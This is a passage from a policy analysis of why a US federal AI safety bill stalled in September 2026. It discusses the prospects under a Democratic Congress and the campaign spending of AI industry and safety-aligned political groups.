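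Trump went further on social media, calling the danger a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He claimed that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Other Republicans gave more ordinary reasons for delay:

- John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no proposal ready for a vote and pointed to the short time left and other priorities.
- Ted Cruz wanted his committee to consider a bill but was unsure of getting agreement between the parties.
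- John Thune, the majority leader, supported his own talks with Amy Klobuchar but did not know whether they would gain "any traction".

Democrats were also divided. Some disliked the FRONTIER Act because of its preemption clause, although House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing. Maria Cantwell opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Safety groups had the same objection, so opposition to the bill came partly from people who wanted stronger rules.

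These obstacles are enough to explain why no bill passed in September. If the Speaker refuses to bring a bill to the floor, the House can vote on it only through procedures that rarely succeed, and a president's opposition to a bill makes it harder for members of his party to support it.

However, Trump's opposition was not necessarily independent of industry money. The Campaign Legal Center argues that AI donors focused first on his incoming administration, beginning in late 2024, and turned to Congress only after those donations had brought clear returns. Brockman's $25 million for Trump's super PAC in 2025 fits that account. If the donations did shape Trump's policy, any study of congressional races alone would miss the industry's most effective political donations.

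The group campaigns against large donations and has an interest in finding that they influence policy. Trump had other reasons to oppose regulation, including competition with China and his general dislike of Biden's policies. An industry would likely support a president who already agreed with it, so the donations may not have caused the policy.

Donations do not easily explain what Trump did next. On 29 September, about two weeks after his "hoax" posts, the White House announced its accord with AI companies. The Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October and commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biology and model control. It also asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up incident reporting, according to Hashim and Irwin. Leading the Future had received no new money in the previous quarter, while the incidents and public alarm had grown.

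The White House's measures may have reduced the pressure for a law. Hawley said the administration was already testing models informally. He welcomed this but wanted a more formal process so that the testing would continue. Members less committed than Hawley could decide that the president has dealt with the problem.

### Prospects for the new Congress

When the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor of each chamber, so the Republican leaders who declined to schedule votes in September will no longer be able to block a bill that way. Cantwell, who wants independent testing and strong federal standards, is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee.

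Democrats will also still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto requires two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. A bill that barely reaches 60 votes in the Senate would therefore become law only if he does not veto it.

Preemption could return as Trump's condition for signing a bill. He has wanted to override state AI laws since at least December 2025, and his officials have now accepted audits and incident reporting in some form. Democrats could offer him one national standard in return for binding rules. They would then face the same complaints from safety groups as Trahan did, but they would have more power to insist on a strict standard.

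In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the election could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight, but does not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws. Tougher oversight is the safer prediction because committees can hold hearings and demand documents from AI companies without the president's approval. What they learn could make a later bill harder to oppose.

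Investors seem to have expected the new majority to matter. Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election. Many things affect share prices, and investors may have been thinking about data centers rather than frontier model testing. But the drop makes it harder to argue that the industry considered the election unimportant.

### The networks' money and 2028

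Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, enough for two more campaigns the size of its attack on Bores. If 60 members sponsored a safety bill, as in the hypothetical example, two attacks would give each of them about a 3% risk of becoming a target. If an attack lowered a member's chance of winning by 5 points, sponsoring the bill would lower it by less than 0.2 points on average. Sponsoring a popular bill would easily be worth that risk.

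If Leading the Future instead named one or two bill authors in advance, as it did with Bores, members might leave the drafting to colleagues in very safe seats.

Hashim and Irwin suspect that Leading the Future and its remaining donors will regroup and prepare a more partisan plan for 2028, though the network has announced no such plan. In mid-October they predicted that it would make no big moves before the election. It had reported spending $28.4 million by then, and its final total was about $9 million higher, with much of the increase spent on the South Carolina race.

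If Leading the Future became a Republican group, it would have less to offer the party that will control Congress for the next two years. Conway's regret suggests that the group may already be losing the Democratic donors who would help it stay bipartisan.

The safety-aligned groups still had donors in October, but much less is known about their reserves. Guardrails Alliance announced $1.65 million in new donations that month, and Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, the California legislator behind the state's frontier AI law. The totals for candidate spending by Public First's own super PACs do not include such gifts.

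Public First Action does not publish its accounts, so outsiders, including members of Congress who want to rely on its promise to defend them, cannot tell how much money it has left for 2028.

Either side could quickly replace the money it has spent. Andreessen Horowitz's founders gave Leading the Future $25 million on one day in February 2026, and another donation of that size would more than double what it has left.
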